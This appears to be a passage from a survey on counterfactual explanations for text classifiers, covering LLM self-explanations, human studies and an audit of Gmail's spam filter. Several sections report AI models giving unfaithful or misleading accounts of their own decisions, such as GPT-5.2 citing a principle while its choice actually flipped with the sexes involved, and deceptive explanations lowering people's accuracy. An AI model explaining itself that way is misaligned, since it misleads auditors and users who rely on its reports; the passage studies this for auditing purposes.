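Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with the German Credit dataset, which describes each applicant with 20 features. With a common black-box classifier, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. They also generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from one classifier and tried them on another that had reached the same decision, and fewer than half worked on both. On a breast cancer dataset, linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single variable, while a random forest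 with a similarly low error rate had none.

Suppose deleting either the word "shocking" or the publisher's name changes the label a fake-news classifier gives an article. A provider who reports only the first edit is telling the truth, but an auditor looking for shortcuts won't see the evidence that the classifier relies on the publisher's name. Providers can also supply explanations that mislead in ways that are harder to notice.

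Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor with enough access to check explanations should ignore them and test the classifier directly. Even a basic consistency check requires queries, which the auditor could instead use to look for unequal treatment or other problems. They add that researchers don't yet know exactly which legally relevant properties an auditor can assess from outputs alone.

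The argument against explanations supplied by the provider is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to counterfactuals that auditors make themselves, because choosing the texts, the edits and the measure of distance takes most of the discretion away from the provider. Testing a classifier directly for unequal treatment often means changing one attribute in many texts and comparing the labels, which is making counterfactuals according to a fixed plan.

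An auditor could also limit the provider's discretion by agreeing on disclosure rules in advance. For short messages, the auditor could ask for every deletion of up to three words that changes the label, then repeat the search on a few messages to check whether the provider left any out. The provider could then no longer choose which counterfactuals to disclose, though it would still have chosen the classifier.

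Even without such an agreement, a supplied counterfactual may be worth checking with a query. If a provider reports that changing a country's name turned a positive review negative, the auditor can check this immediately, and the provider's motives don't affect the result. But if none of the supplied counterfactuals mention a country, the auditor has learned very little, because the provider may have had others to choose from.

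## Language models explaining their own classifications

A large language model that classifies texts from a prompt can also write the counterfactuals. After the model marks a message as spam, a user can prompt it to edit the message into one it would have marked "not spam". The result, a self-generated counterfactual, requires no thesaurus, training data or separate generator.

A language model that writes counterfactuals for another classifier has no access to the classifier's internal workings, but a model explaining its own labels might. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out that the same weights produce both the label and the edit, so the model could in principle draw on whatever determined the label. It could also produce a successful edit by imitating how people judge and rewrite texts instead, but then, like FIZLE,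 it would be unlikely to reveal a shortcut that people don't use.

Madsen and colleagues also varied whether the prompts asked how the model itself would classify a text or how a human would. This had little effect on how often counterfactuals from Meta's Llama 2 changed the label. That result fits the second possibility better but doesn't prove it.

### Checking the edit in a fresh conversation

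In one example, Llama 2 rejects a CV for a software job. Asked for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer to "yes", it replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. To check whether this edit changes the answer, an auditor has to submit the edited CV in a new conversation, because the original one still contains the request for a "yes", which may itself lead the model to give that answer.

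Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested whether seven models gave their own edited texts the intended label, both with the earlier conversation visible and in a fresh one. On a task about people's incomes, Mistral Small 24B gave the intended label for 99% of its edited texts with the earlier conversation, but for only 53% without it. On school maths problems, the figures were 86% and 0%. Seeing the earlier conversation can also lower the figure. On film reviews, a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the intended label for 54% with it and 92% without it. A provider who ran the check in the same conversation could therefore report nearly perfect validity for edits that fail about half the time in a fresh one.

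The check should also use the provider's normal classification prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking a model for explanations can make its answers less accurate, so a label given with an explanation may differ from the one the filter gives in everyday use.

A language model can give different answers to the same text, even with the same prompt. Suppose a filter marks a borderline message as spam in 60% of runs. If the first run gives "spam", a second run on the unchanged message will still give "not spam" 40% of the time, so an edit that has no effect would appear valid 40% of the time. The auditor should run both the original and the edited text several times and compare how often each is marked as spam.

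Madsen and colleagues warn that a failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a valid counterfactual. But someone who asks only once still gets the faulty explanation, which may be as convincing as a valid one.

### Large edits that work and small edits that fail

Nobody can list every possible text, so researchers can rarely tell how far a counterfactual is from the nearest possible one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* avoids this problem by using three tasks with few possible inputs. The models predict whether a person earns over $50,000 from their age and education (1,920 combinations), whether a house costs over $1.5 million from its area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600), or whether a patient has heart disease from four characteristics (1,936). The researchers recorded each model's prediction for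 every combination, which gave them its entire decision boundary. They could then check whether an edit was valid and find the nearest input with the other label.

They tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The distance between two inputs $z$ and $z'$ with $p$ features was

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

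where the denominator is the full range of feature $k$. On the income task, ages run from 17 to 96, so changing only the age from 30 to 40 gives a distance of (10/79)/2, or about 0.06. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original minus the distance of the nearest valid one.

One prompt simply asked the model to revise the input so that its answer would change. The other asked for the smallest revision that would do so and explained how to calculate the distance. These are the averages over the seven models:

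| Task | Prompt | Valid | Excess distance | Nearest counterfactual found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | free | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | minimal | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | free | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | minimal | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | free | 98% | 0.36 | 0.09% |
| Heart disease | minimal | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

With the free prompt, the models nearly always changed the label but edited far more than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of the time it returned the largest house in the dataset, which has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That edit is valid, but it shows almost nothing about where the boundary is.

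When asked for minimal edits, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30%, with individual models between 10% and 67%. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact minimal edit in 2.89% of cases with the free prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. The small excess distances in the table overstate how well the models did, because they include only valid edits, and a tiny edit can succeed only if the original is already close to the boundary.

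For an auditor who doesn't check the edits, minimal edits that fail to change the classifier's label are more dangerous than oversized ones. An oversized edit does change the label, whereas a failed edit misleads the auditor about where the decision boundary is.

### Ruling out simpler causes

The researchers tested several other possible reasons for the failures, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. They had o3 write 20 versions of each prompt, and none produced edits that were both valid and minimal. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, also made little difference.

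Changing the distance measure didn't help. With three alternatives, including one based on similarity of meaning, 12% to 13% of the minimal edits were valid, compared with 15% for the original measure. The study presents these as results for house prices, but the row for the original measure repeats the figures for income, so it isn't clear which task the comparison used.

An unstable boundary would make the task unfair, because a correct edit might fail on the next run. To test the boundary's stability, the researchers asked the income question in 50 different wordings. The predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid edits remained invalid under all 50 wordings.

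Some models had trouble with the distance itself. When the models without step-by-step reasoning were asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, they were right 58% to 72% of the time. But the two DeepSeek models and o3 were right at least 98% of the time and still failed at the main task.

The most likely remaining cause is that the models didn't predict their own answers well. In 30 written reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict its own answers, and the model often referred to the classifier as if it were a different system. A six-step prompt that told the model to predict its own answer to each candidate raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The traces are weaker evidence than the failure rates because written reasoning may not reflect everything that affects the output.

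### From tables to texts

These tasks have only two to four features, and the researchers expect models to do worse with more. That seems reasonable for exact minimality, but valid edits could well be easier to find in text. To find a valid minimal edit on the income task, a model has to identify its own threshold, such as the age at which its prediction changes. In a film review, one word can reverse the opinion, and any competent reader can tell which words do.

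Spam is probably somewhere in between. A model can change the label by turning a prize message into "see you at dinner", but like returning the largest house, that is a bigger change than necessary. To make a small edit, it has to predict whether removing the prize would be enough or whether the reply number would still trigger the filter. For fake news, even a valid edit can be as ambiguous as the one to the Obama headline. The failure rates in the tables therefore don't carry over directly to spam, review sentiment or fake news.

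Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results on film reviews show a similar trade-off. One of their two prompts asked only for a counterfactual, while the other asked the model to list the words behind its label and then change only those. The next table gives edit size as the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text, averaged over valid counterfactuals.

| Model | Free: valid | Free: size | Listed words: valid | Listed words: size |
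|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 80% | 24% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42% | 83% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 76% | 95% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98% | 48% | 83% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 59% | 73% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 72% | 86% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 49% | 76% | 47% |

For five of the seven models, the second prompt led to fewer valid edits and made the edits smaller. Most models still had far higher validity here than with minimal edits on the tables. Many of the edits were also very large.

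Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got better results from large models. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, using prompts that all asked for minimal changes. On film reviews with the plainest prompt, the flip rate was 0.03 for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) and 0.94 for Qwen 72B, whose edits changed about 22% of the text. Llama 70B had a flip rate of 0.82 and changed about 12% of the text. Across both tasks, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

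Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to list the important words before writing the edit. With Qwen 72B, this halved the size of the edits but lowered the flip rate from 0.94 to 0.83. With Llama 70B, the edits became smaller and the flip rate rose to 0.89, so smaller edits to text don't always mean a lower flip rate. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing words first makes the explanations less faithful. Their figures support this only against a third prompt, which kept the original classification in the conversation while the model wrote its edit. Compared with the plainest prompt, the average flip rate on film reviews was practically unchanged (0.59 against 0.58).

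Both Kalyvas and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues call the flip rate "faithfulness", but a changed label shows only that the edit changes the classification. The plainest prompt in the newer study refers to "the classifier" without telling the model that the classification is its own, so a high flip rate may come entirely from general knowledge of how reviews express opinions. An auditor could test this by submitting the same edits to a different language model. If they change its labels just as often, they reveal little that is specific to the classifier under audit.

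### Do the edits change the right words?

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of the changes fell within passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. On film reviews, the share was 29% to 54% with the simplest prompt, and larger models generally scored higher. The score measures agreement with people, so if a classifier relied on a rating such as "8/10" that the annotators hadn't marked, an edit to the rating would be a good explanation but would lower the score.

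In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the words a model names as important affect its classification. They asked Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o for the most important words in a review, either directly or after the model had written a counterfactual. They then blanked out those words, had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and checked whether the label changed.

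Results were slightly better when the model wrote a counterfactual first. For GPT-4o on short film reviews, replacing the single most important word changed the label in 69% of cases, compared with 62% when the researchers asked directly. They used only 100 reviews per dataset, so each figure has a margin of error of nearly 10 points and the improvement could be due to chance.

The test is also too easy on short texts. Replacing three words changed the label for at least 93% of product reviews, but the reviews averaged only 11 words and the model could insert words like "terrible". Replacing three words picked at random might have worked nearly as well. Tan and colleagues compared only different ways of asking the model, so their results don't show how much it mattered which words were replaced.

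There is no agreed alternative measure of faithfulness. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared free-text explanations written by people, by the model itself and by another model, using them as worked examples in prompts. Two measures of faithfulness disagreed on about half of the self-generated explanations. Part of this disagreement may come from the scoring, because one measure counted only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the other had counted three-quarters as faithful, the two would have disagreed on at least half even if they had ranked the explanations identically.

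The study also shows that better accuracy isn't a sign of faithful explanations. On a sarcasm task, choosing the explanations that scored lowest on one measure of faithfulness improved average accuracy by 11 points over a random choice, while choosing those that scored highest improved it by 4. None of the six tasks involved spam, reviews or news, but a provider would still be wrong to cite improved accuracy as evidence that its explanations are faithful.

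### Evidence from newer models

Much stronger models have come out since these tests of self-generated counterfactuals, so the exact failure rates may be out of date. But greater ability may not solve the problem. The more capable models didn't consistently do better on the tabular tasks, and the large gains from size in Kalyvas and colleagues' study came from models much smaller than today's best.

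Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic about self-explanation in general. Two of them had also worked on the tabular study of counterfactuals. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about matters such as health, income and moral dilemmas. A second language model saw the first model's answer to one case and had to predict its answer to the other, with and without the first model's explanation. The gain is

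$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

so if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 30% of the errors. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations that a model gave of its own answers also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence that models have useful information about themselves that outsiders lack, although the advantage is small.

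Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. An auditor looking for unequal treatment would have found nothing suspicious in the explanation, but resubmitting the case with that one change revealed the problem.

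These explanations were in free text, so the study doesn't show whether newer models can write counterfactuals that are both valid and minimal.

### Searching from outside

An auditor can avoid relying on the model's account of itself by editing the text with a separate program and submitting each version. SEDC and Growing Net work on a language model as they do on any other classifier, but they need many more requests. For a 20-word message, the costs are roughly:

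| Approach | Requests |
|---|---|
| Self-generated counterfactual with one check | 3 |
| SEDC, if it deletes three words without backtracking | 57 |
| LIME or SHAP, as Tan and colleagues estimate | 100 to 1,000 |
| Every deletion of up to three words | 1,350 |
| Growing Net, per round | 2,000 |

Tan and colleagues consider 100 to 1,000 requests per text impractical. That is a fair objection for a company that wants to explain every decision, but an auditor can work with a sample. At a tenth of a cent per request, trying every deletion of up to three words in 100 messages of 20 words each would cost $135.

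Random variation causes more trouble in a search than in a single check. If the filter gives an unusual answer in 1% of runs, 1,350 harmless edits will produce about 13 false counterfactuals. The auditor should rerun every apparent counterfactual. Ten more runs for each of the 13 would add only 130 requests.

An approach that needs less computation is to start from a valid self-generated counterfactual and shrink it. If the model replaced eight words, there are $2^8 - 2 = 254$ ways to keep some of the replacements and restore the original words elsewhere. Testing them all reveals the smallest part of the edit that still changes the label. This removes much of the unnecessary editing that models do when unconstrained, though a smaller counterfactual with different words might still exist.

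The model's own suggestions can also widen an outside search, because they can include edits that SEDC and Growing Net never try, such as adding a greeting. An auditor can test each suggestion in a fresh conversation, and a bad one wastes only a few requests.

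## Whether explanations help people predict and judge a classifier

An audit ends with a person drawing a conclusion about the classifier, so it matters whether explanations make that conclusion more accurate. Researchers have measured this in different ways that are easy to confuse. Explanations may help people predict how the classifier will label a new text, help them notice when its labels are wrong, or only make them feel better informed. An auditor looking for shortcuts mainly needs to predict the classifier's behavior, while an analyst who works with a spam filter's verdicts every day needs to spot its errors.

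### Predicting the classifier's next label

In a simulation test, people try to predict the classifier's output, even when they think it will be wrong. In the forward version, they study texts with explanations and then predict the labels of new texts. In the counterfactual version, they see a text with its label and an explanation, and then predict the label of an edited version.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with 32 undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics courses. Some predicted how a neural network would classify sentences from film reviews, and others worked with tabular data about people's incomes. The network was right about 81% of the time, so participants could have scored well by judging the reviews themselves. To prevent this, the researchers chose equal numbers of examples that the network had classified correctly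 and incorrectly. Participants made the same predictions before and after they saw explanations, and the change in accuracy measures how much the explanations helped.

One of the five methods, Decision Boundary, gives a counterfactual explanation. It samples edited versions of the review, picks the one that changes the classifier's label with the fewest changed words, and shows how each edit changes the classifier's score. Prototype points to a similar training example, and Composite combines the other four methods. On film reviews, participants averaged 62.7% before they saw any explanations.

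| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% margin | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | ±9.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | ±9.4 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | ±9.7 | 4.45 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | ±13.3 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +3.8 | ±11.1 | 4.47 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The margins of error are wide, so the counterfactuals could have raised accuracy by up to 11 points or lowered it by up to 15. When Hase and Bansal pooled the reviews with the income data, Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, and LIME improved predictions on the income data by 11.3 points. These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Prototype is also itself a classifier, so an auditor can't use it to explain a provider's classifier.

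One example from the study shows why a counterfactual may not help. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and labelled the Decision Boundary counterfactual, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", negative. Participants had to predict the label of "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". It was negative, but only 7 of 13 responses were right after participants saw an explanation from one of the methods. The counterfactual shows only that this combination of word changes flips the label. To predict the label of the other sentence, a participant would also have to know whether "teary" affects the network as "sappy" does, and whether replacing "rich" matters.

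Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest rating for film reviews but improved predictions by only one point. Across 640 responses, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction. Any relationship is too weak for ratings to be a useful guide to whether an explanation improves predictions.

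An auditor who finds an explanation convincing can run a small simulation test by writing down the labels they expect for 50 new or edited texts and then submitting the texts to the classifier. If the predictions are no better than they were before the auditor saw the explanation, the auditor has learned little about the classifier from it.

### Editing reviews to lower the classifier's confidence

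Prediction may be too strict a test, because people can learn something about a classifier without being able to weigh every word in a text. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, therefore also asked people to edit texts. Their classifiers distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid writers. People can tell the two apart only about 60% of the time, compared with 89.8% for BERT, so participants had few useful intuitions.

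The 173 participants first guessed the classifier's label for a review. They then had three minutes to lower its confidence in that label without changing the experience the review described. For instance, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but couldn't add that the staff were unfriendly. Permitted edits preserve the correct label, so a successful one is an adversarial example.

Everyone could see the classifier's confidence change as they typed. Some groups also saw explanations during training, but nobody saw them in the test rounds. These are the results for BERT, with the last two columns from the test rounds:

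| Explanation during training | Labels guessed correctly | Labels changed by editing | Average drop in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights and a list of the imitation's top words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

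None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the label. But people who had seen the weights and top words of the linear model that imitates BERT changed BERT's label two and a half times as often as people who had seen no explanation. Guessing a label requires judging the combined effect of all the words in a review, whereas knowing a few influential words can be enough to lower BERT's confidence.

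Arora and colleagues built the imitation by running about 13,700 more hotel reviews through BERT and training a linear classifier to predict BERT's labels. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the reviews. An auditor who sees only the outputs could do the same if the provider allowed that many queries. The top words are evidence about the model rather than about a single decision, and each successful edit tests them directly.

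People can follow an explanation without benefiting from it. In 67% of cases, participants shown LIME explanations first replaced one of the 20% of words that LIME had highlighted most strongly. They still did no better than people without explanations.

The results for a simpler, linear classifier are less clear than Arora and colleagues suggest. In the test, people who had seen the classifier's actual word weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for people who had not. They call the difference significant, but their 95% interval for it runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

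### Predicting newer language models

The classifiers in these experiments are old, but a newer study of people predicting a language model's answers had a similar result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a variation of it. With GPT-4's own explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

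Hong and Roth's conclusion that the explanations help people is weakly supported, because a two-point difference over 700 answers could easily be due to chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. In other cases, participants who had been right without the explanation changed their prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail.

When Hong and Roth used language models in place of people, the average gains were much larger, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanations. So the gains Mayne and colleagues measured with language models as predictors may not apply to human auditors.

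Even with language models as predictors, the gains depend on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five predictors, including Claude Opus 4.8, and found that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. Mayne and colleagues used pairs of similar cases, while this study examined unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Auditors usually care more about mistakes, so the less encouraging result may be more relevant to them.

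### Accuracy gained by following the classifier

Other experiments ask people to judge the text itself, with the classifier's help. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used the same collection of genuine and fake hotel reviews and a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. People were right 51.1% of the time without help, 61.9% when they saw the classifier's label, and 72.5% when its ten most important words were also highlighted.

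It looks as if the highlighting helped people judge the reviews, but they may simply have agreed with the classifier more often. If people accept a share $t$ of its labels without being able to tell right ones from wrong ones, and the classifier's accuracy is $m$, their own accuracy will be

$$t\,m + (1-t)(1-m)$$

With highlighting, people accepted 78.7% of the labels, so this formula gives

$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 = 0.712$$

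The actual figure was 72.5%, so spotting the classifier's errors could account for only about one point. If the classifier had been right 60% of the time, accepting the same share of its labels would have given an accuracy of just 56%.

Two other results support this interpretation. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words, people still accepted more labels than they did without highlighting (73.4%). People also accepted more labels when told the classifier was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. Adding "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of that effect.

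Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people the classifier's patterns before they judged whether reviews were fake or genuine. After a short tutorial, people judged about 60% of the reviews correctly without further help. They reached about 70% when the researchers coloured the important words red for "fake" and green for "genuine", which nearly reveals the label. About 90% of participants found the most popular tutorial useful, but its effect on accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of any other tutorial.

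People did better with tutorials and highlights from a linear classifier than with those from BERT, although BERT was more accurate. This fits with the success of the linear imitation in the editing experiment. In both studies, people made better use of words with fixed weights than of explanations that change from review to review.

### Convincing explanations of real and false news

People judging news may also follow an explanation whether or not it is right. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, asked 213 people to judge claims about COVID-19 using explanations from GPT-4o. "Content" explanations discussed the claim's wording, and "social" explanations discussed the speaker and the context. Some people saw both kinds, which either agreed or conflicted. Each explanation argued that the claim was true or misleading, though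 participants didn't see GPT-4o's verdict itself.

| Explanation | Claims judged correctly | Usefulness (1 to 7) | Felt understanding of the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – | – |
| Content | 73.1% | 4.39 | 4.00 |
| Social | 70.6% | 4.55 | 3.70 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 | 4.66 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 | 3.67 |

Showing people both kinds of explanation raised accuracy by 27 points when the two agreed. When they conflicted, accuracy was not significantly better than with no explanation, yet people rated the conflicting pair more useful than either kind alone. A provider that relied on users' ratings of usefulness could therefore choose a design that doesn't help them.

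The gain depends on how often the explanations point to the right answer. In the larger pool that Gong and colleagues drew their claims from, GPT-4o's verdicts were right 67% of the time, but apparently only 44% of the time when its two explanations agreed. The explanations participants saw must have been much more accurate than those in the pool, or participants couldn't have scored 85% by following them.

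Wrong explanations have the opposite effect. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), deceptive explanations lowered people's accuracy in judging news headlines by 14 points compared with no feedback, increasing belief in false headlines and reducing belief in true ones. This is consistent with the gains in the COVID-19 experiment, because in both cases people moved towards the conclusion the explanation supported. Si, Goyal and colleagues also found, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), that people checking claims relied too much on a language model when its explanation was wrong.

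Later work provides further evidence that feeling informed is a poor guide to accuracy. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people who relied on an explanation trusted misleading explanations almost as much as honest ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it, and they also came away with more trust in AI. This second study tested conversations rather than explanations of a classifier's verdict.

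None of these news experiments used counterfactuals. An edit that turns "fabricated" into "real" contains no argument that a story is false, so it may persuade people less than a fluent paragraph would. That is only a guess, since readers might still take a highlighted word like "shocking" as evidence against the story.

### Spam and phishing e-mails

Experiments on e-mail filters don't always separate how informed people feel from how well they judge e-mails or the filter. In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025), 30 people tried a phishing detector on e-mails of their choice and said whether its explanations were clear and useful. Their answers can't show whether they became better at recognising phishing or at noticing the detector's mistakes.

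*PiMRef* (2025) tested whether explanations help people identify phishing, using ten e-mails and 20 volunteers in two groups. But all five phishing e-mails were invitations from conferences or journals, and all five harmless ones were security notices, so a volunteer could have separated them by topic alone. The researchers also counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so an explanation could raise scores just by making people less likely to answer "unsure".

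Planting errors is a better way to measure whether people spot them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) gives each of 167 security analysts a queue of 25 e-mails, in which an AI agent wrongly clears one malicious e-mail and wrongly flags one harmless one. For a malicious e-mail that imitated Microsoft 365, the researchers reused the justification from a genuine Microsoft 365 message. An analyst who trusts the agent too much will do worse on the two planted errors, even while doing better on the other 23 e-mails.

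This design still can't isolate the effect of explanations, because the analysts who saw the agent's short rationales also saw its verdicts and a statement of its accuracy, and their queue was sorted by verdict. The trial would need another group that saw everything except the rationales.

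## Audits of filters and classifiers in use

An auditor of Gmail's spam filter can't retrain it, see everything it takes into account or get an explanation of a verdict. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, audited the Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo filters from outside by signing up for campaign e-mail and counting how much went to the spam folder. Republican committees then used the results in a complaint and a lawsuit against Google, but neither established why Gmail's filter treated the two parties' mail so differently.

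### Campaign e-mail in the 2020 US election

Iqbal and colleagues created 102 accounts, 34 with each service, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. From 1 July to 30 November 2020 they collected 318,108 e-mails, or about 20 per account per day. They left 66 accounts untouched to see what the filters did without guidance from the user.

In the untouched accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican e-mails as spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked 95.8% of Democratic e-mails and 75.4% of Republican ones, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic e-mails. The names, ages and sexes given for the account holders made no difference. Gmail marked a larger share of each party's e-mails as spam in weeks when that party sent more.

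The two parties' e-mails also differ in length, topic and style, which might explain the gap. The researchers would have liked both parties to send identical messages, but they had no way to arrange that, so they compared similar messages instead. For Gmail, they estimated

$$e_i = \Pr(Z_i = 1 \mid X_{i1}, \dots, X_{iK})$$

which is the probability that e-mail $i$ came from a Republican, given $K$ of its features. They then paired each Republican e-mail with the Democratic one whose probability was closest, and dropped it if none was close enough. One comparison used features such as the numbers of words, links, images and special characters. Six others used counts of words typical of campaign topics, such as fundraising. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in all seven.

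Iqbal and colleagues infer that the sender's political affiliation appears to play some role. Because their comparison didn't account for the sender's reputation, it better supports a weaker claim, that the measured features of the text don't explain most of the gap. They left out the sender's mail server, reasoning that over 80% of each party's mail came through four large marketing companies, which a filter was unlikely to penalise. But the parties had only two of the four companies in common, Amazon and MailGun. The pairs are also separate e-mails rather than edited versions of one text, and their wording can differ a lot even when the statistical model rates them as equally likely to be Republican.

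The remaining 36 accounts tested whether the filters respond to users. In 12 of them the researchers opened every e-mail, which had little effect on any of the three services. In the others they repeatedly moved e-mails into or out of the spam folder. These are the shares that Gmail marked as spam:

| What the user did | Democratic e-mails | Republican e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
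| Moved everything in the inbox to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved everything in spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

All these accounts subscribed to the same mailing lists, so differences in the e-mails' wording can't explain the drop from 67.6% to 5.3%. Outlook and Yahoo barely responded when the researchers moved e-mails out of the spam folder.

Iqbal and colleagues say they have no reason to believe that the services created the biases deliberately. The filters may have learned from voters who marked some campaigns' e-mails as spam. The FEC's *MUR 7991* (2023) summarises a passage of the published version in which the researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't tell how far the results depended on the number of e-mails a campaign sent, how long it had been active or how many other people had reported it.

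### Google's reply and the court rulings

In April 2022, the Republican National Committee (RNC) and two other party committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign-finance law, that Gmail's filtering amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Democrats. Google replied that its filtering depends on the sender's internet address and domain, on whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and on what users do with the mail. Google also objected that the audit had covered only 34 accounts, though Gmail had 1.5 billion users, and that the two parties hadn't sent the same e-mails.

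The objection to the number of accounts is fairly weak, because Gmail treated the 22 untouched accounts much alike. A better objection is that few people subscribe to 236 campaigns and then never open an e-mail. The results for active accounts support this objection, since Gmail soon marked very little Republican mail as spam once a user had moved such mail out of the spam folder. But those results don't explain why Gmail marked so much more of one party's mail than the other's as spam in the untouched accounts.

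The FEC dismissed the complaint in January 2023. It had to decide whether Google ran the filter to influence an election, and it accepted that the purpose was commercial. It also said that Google hadn't explained specifically why the filter affected the parties differently.

The RNC sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent its e-mails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. The judge dismissed the case in 2023, and Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Protects Gmail's Spam Filter* (2023) quotes his view that the allegation of bad faith didn't rise "above the speculative level". Courthouse News' *GOP suit against Google tossed* reports that he dismissed an amended version in 2024, this time with prejudice, so the RNC couldn't amend it again.

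The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026, in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, without ruling on whether the filter was biased. The judges held that the RNC couldn't sue under California's civil rights statute because it had never used or tried to use Gmail, and that Google owed it no duty of care. They also refused an injunction because, by the RNC's own account, the problem had stopped in October 2022.

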